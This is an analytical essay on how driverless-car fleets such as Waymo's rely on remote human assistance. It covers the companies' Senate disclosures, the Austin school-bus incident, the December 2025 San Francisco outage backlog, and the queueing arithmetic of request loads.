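At the junction, a car with a 0.5% chance of being wrong should ask a person for help if the answer will come in 15 seconds, and drive on without asking if it will take five minutes. So when a car should ask depends on how busy the people answering are. The table is crude because it leaves out the fact that a mistake at freeway speed does more harm than one on a side street. Including this would lower the figures in the bottom row.

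A driver travelling at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react to a stopped car and then brakes hard needs about 104 metres to stop. Companies therefore want their vehicles to leave the freeway before waiting for help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told the US Senate that if a lorry's request for help went unanswered, the lorry would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If a Waymo car stops partly in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. At that speed the car takes about 17 seconds to cover 15 metres. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

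In other places, a stopped car becomes dangerous only when someone else needs to get past. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Some cars had blocked crews heading to an emergency, and others had blocked a fire station's entrance. During a shooting in Austin in 2026, a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

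A person who blocks a fire engine will usually move when a firefighter shouts. With a driverless car, San Francisco's crews work through a longer procedure:

1. They try to direct the car with hand signals.
2. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone.
3. A company employee tries to reposition the car remotely.
4. If that fails too, the company can release the controls, and a firefighter drives the car away.

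A car that stops at a junction and waits for help may not meet the definition of Level 4. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help, but the standard leaves room for argument about what counts as one. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues for a minimum requirement. If a car waiting for remote assistance pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it is arguably better described as Level 3, because it depends on a person to get out of trouble. His argument is strongest for cars that stay put until somebody answers, and weaker for cars that pause for a few seconds and then work out what to do themselves, as a careful driver would.

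### How remote assistance works

Waymo has described its procedure in most detail, in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and in its letter to the Senate:

1. The software meets an ambiguous scene and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently go on.
2. The request goes to a free agent with the certificate for that kind of question.
3. The agent watches live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind to see what happened earlier.
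4. The agent answers the question, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane, or proposes a path.
5. The driving system compares the advice with what its sensors now detect, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.

A typical question is which lane some oddly placed cones are meant to close. Agents also do simpler jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean. The driving system keeps driving while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says the system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. In one of the company's examples, an agent proposed a route around an obstacle, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to cross that route. A separate American team deals with collisions, police and towing, and roadside staff collect cars that cannot move.

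The average request takes "a matter of seconds" from question to answer, including the time the agent needs to look. That is too slow to help a car avoid a collision, and Waymo doesn't claim that it can. Motional, another operator, says its cars are typically stationary or moving very slowly when they get help.

Other companies give their agents different powers. The delays below come mainly from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. They are the times data takes to travel one way, excluding the agent's thinking time.

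| Company | What an agent can do | Where agents work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | answer questions, propose a lane or path | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
| Tesla | advise, change the path, drive the car as a last resort | Texas, California | not given |
| Zoox | assess the scene, suggest a path | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | suggest a manoeuvre or approve the car's own proposal | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
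| Motional | approve a plan or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Aurora | give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | not given |

Unlike other companies, Tesla lets its remote agents drive the car. If every other option has failed, they can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. A few of Tesla's reported crashes happened while an agent was driving remotely.

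The other six companies insist that their agents never drive. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Koopman accepts that Waymo's agents don't fully operate the cars, but calls them drivers "in a very real sense". Both descriptions can be accurate, because steering a car and deciding what it should do are separate jobs. At May Mobility, the software steers, but it needs an agent's approval for choices that take the car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior".

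### What the companies would not tell the Senate

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies on 3 February 2026 and published his findings on 31 March. He asked how often their cars request help and what share of help sessions changes the car's driving plan. Every company refused to give figures. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that companies count differently, so its numbers could mislead. Waymo called the data a trade secret and added that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the software resolves most of them itself.

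Waymo's last point is fair, but it applies only to half of what the senator asked. A request that the car settles for itself shows caution, but an answer that changes the car's plan shows that the car depends on a person. Companies could publish the number of such answers per million miles, which would be a much better measure than the number of requests. Motional came closest to reporting a trend. Unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now. These figures are shares, so they don't show whether the total rose or fell.

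The numbers Waymo does publish set only a loose limit on how often its cars get help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February, for 3,000 cars that drove over 4 million miles a week, or about 400 miles a minute. If each answer took half a minute, 70 agents could give at most 140 answers a minute, about one for every 2.8 miles. The real rate is presumably far lower, since agents can't work nonstop, but outsiders can't tell whether a car gets an answer every 30 miles or every 3,000.

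Markey's office also criticised Waymo for being the only company with agents abroad. About half of Waymo's agents work overseas and hold Philippine driving licences. The office considers their longer delay dangerous, though it concedes that no research has identified a delay that makes remote assistance unsafe. The extra tenth of a second matters little when agents are advising a car that has stopped or is crawling. The office's concern about licences is more reasonable, because agents answer questions about road rules, which differ between countries. Waymo says it trains the overseas agents in local rules and leaves the most complex tasks to Americans.

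### Austin, 12 January 2026

In the best-documented case of a person giving a driverless car the wrong answer, the answer sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus in Austin. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, this happened on a clear, dry morning on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction and a 35 mph limit. The bus was heading west in the right lane.

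The eastbound Waymo stopped. Three passenger vehicles passed in the westbound lane beside the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle went by in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, as did the vehicle behind it, bringing the total to six vehicles.

The car's first response was correct, and it would have obeyed the law if it had waited until the bus left. Instead, it asked a person for help, which led it to break the law. The December recall was for a different problem, a software defect that made cars move on to clear the way for a bus.

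The NTSB has not explained why the agent said no. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, since the preliminary account names no probable cause. The following explanations are guesses. The agent might have looked at a moment when the flashing lights were dark, or the passing traffic may have made the bus look inactive. The wording of the question could also have contributed, because it didn't mention the stop arms and it asked two things at once, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

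Markey's office argues that the Austin event casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance may hold only for some kinds of advice. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. When it asks a person a question that it could not answer itself, it has no such check on the reply. In Austin the lane ahead was clear, so there was no obstacle for the sensors to detect.

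The software could still have given the answer less weight. Suppose it had put the chance that the signals were active at 90%, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time (both numbers are invented). After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

which is far too high to drive past a bus that may be loading children. If the software had started at 50%, the chance would still be 2%. A second agent who independently said no would bring the 16% down to about 0.4%. Waiting for a second opinion would have cost little, because a bus picking up children soon moves on. Waymo says that its software can reject an answer, but not how it weighs one against its own estimate.

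Eleven days later in Santa Monica, an agent from the same office called 911 after a Waymo hit a child, and later sent the car to the kerb. After a crash, a remote agent can do things the software can't, such as talk to the emergency services, and has more time to act than in the seconds before it.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California drivers should. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks in its early days out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars sent so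 many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for an answer in already crowded junctions.

Waymo at first spoke in general terms, telling the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). San Francisco's fullest account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the emergency services.

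| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the burning substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:36 p.m. | A crew reaches a fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo blocks another unit on its way there |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine |
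| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports the mayor's text. He had to step in because emergency dispatchers could not get through to Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Dispatchers had already had trouble reaching Waymo during an emergency in June 2025, when it took five calls and a text from the mayor to get a response.

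Waymo later disclosed that 829 of its cars operated in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, an average of almost two per car. It says 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on. That leaves about 64 stops. This fits an account of a March hearing from SFCTA, the county's transport authority, which says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. The same account wrongly gives the number of stops, over 1,500, as the number of robotaxis that stalled.

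Some of the 1,593 stoppages probably had nothing to do with unanswered questions, because human drivers were stuck in the same jams. The city admits that it can't separate the effects of the outage from those of the stalled cars. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most did not concern driverless cars. But staff busy with a disaster don't record every blocked bus, so the city's list of 42 incidents, up from six the previous Saturday, is surely too short. The length of each stoppage is not public. Waymo gave the details to the regulator in confidence and declined at the hearing to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

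Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. That is mostly right, because the cars had a workable rule for dark signals. But the software's requests for confirmation created the load, and somebody had decided how often it should send them.

### How requests pile up

The average number of agents that a fleet keeps busy is

agents busy = cars × (minutes per answer) / (minutes between requests)

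If a thousand cars each ask once every 30 minutes, and each answer takes half a minute, about 17 agents are busy at a time:

1,000 × 0.5 / 30 ≈ 17

If an outage makes every car ask once every 2 minutes, the same fleet needs 250 agents:

1,000 × 0.5 / 2 = 250

On an ordinary day, cars ask for help independently of each other. The number of busy agents then varies by about 4, the square root of its average, so 25 agents would cover nearly every moment. In a power outage, the requests are no longer independent, because every car in the district meets dark traffic signals at once.

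Now suppose the company has 70 agents and the cars ask every 2 minutes when answers come at once, which means that each car drives for 1.5 minutes between an answer and its next question. Seventy agents can finish 140 answers a minute. That keeps only 210 cars driving:

140 × 1.5 = 210

Another 70 cars are getting an answer, and the remaining 720 are standing in the queue. Each waits about five minutes for an answer that takes half a minute:

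720 / 140 ≈ 5.1 minutes

Under these assumptions the company has 28% of the agents it needs, and nearly four fifths of its fleet stands still. Real queues can be worse, because stalled cars block others. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents would have had to free the blocking cars first. He suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, though he calls this speculation. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival may help a car on an empty side street before one that is holding up an ambulance.

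Waymo told the hearing that it had since built a system for ranking problems by urgency and trained more hotline staff. Waymo's program manager for incident response, Sam Cooper, called the delay in communicating with the city "unacceptable", according to The Voice of San Francisco. The company would not say how many cars it has per agent or when it would add capacity.

Hiring 250 agents to cover a rare evening would be expensive, and they would have little to do the rest of the year. Having the cars ask fewer questions is cheaper. If each car asks every 20 minutes instead of every 2, the thousand cars need 25 agents instead of 250. After the outage, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could make fewer checks when crossing junctions where the traffic lights were out. One such update replaces thousands of separate answers, but if it is wrong, the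 whole fleet makes the same mistake.

The city wants regulators to require companies to write emergency plans and test them in exercises with local agencies. A larger disaster might also take down the mobile network. Waymo says its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over, but a street full of stopped traffic may not have one.

### A driver with nobody to ask

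A human driver at a junction where the traffic lights are out has no agent to call, so she has to work out who goes first with the other drivers, as at any four-way stop. If she is lost, she may ask a passenger or follow the car ahead. She may guess wrong, and on the night of the outage police had to direct traffic at many junctions that drivers could not sort out themselves. But each driver makes her own decisions, so a thousand uncertain drivers don't have to wait for the same few agents.

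In Austin, Waymo's car stopped and asked a person for help. The human drivers who passed the bus had nobody to ask, and most of them apparently didn't think they needed to.

People are better than driverless cars at giving up when no answer comes. If a driver sat at a dark junction for five minutes, others would honk and somebody would knock on her window, and she would go or at least move out of the way. A car waiting for remote assistance doesn't respond to that pressure, so its engineers have to decide in advance how long it should wait in each kind of place and what it should do when the time runs out.
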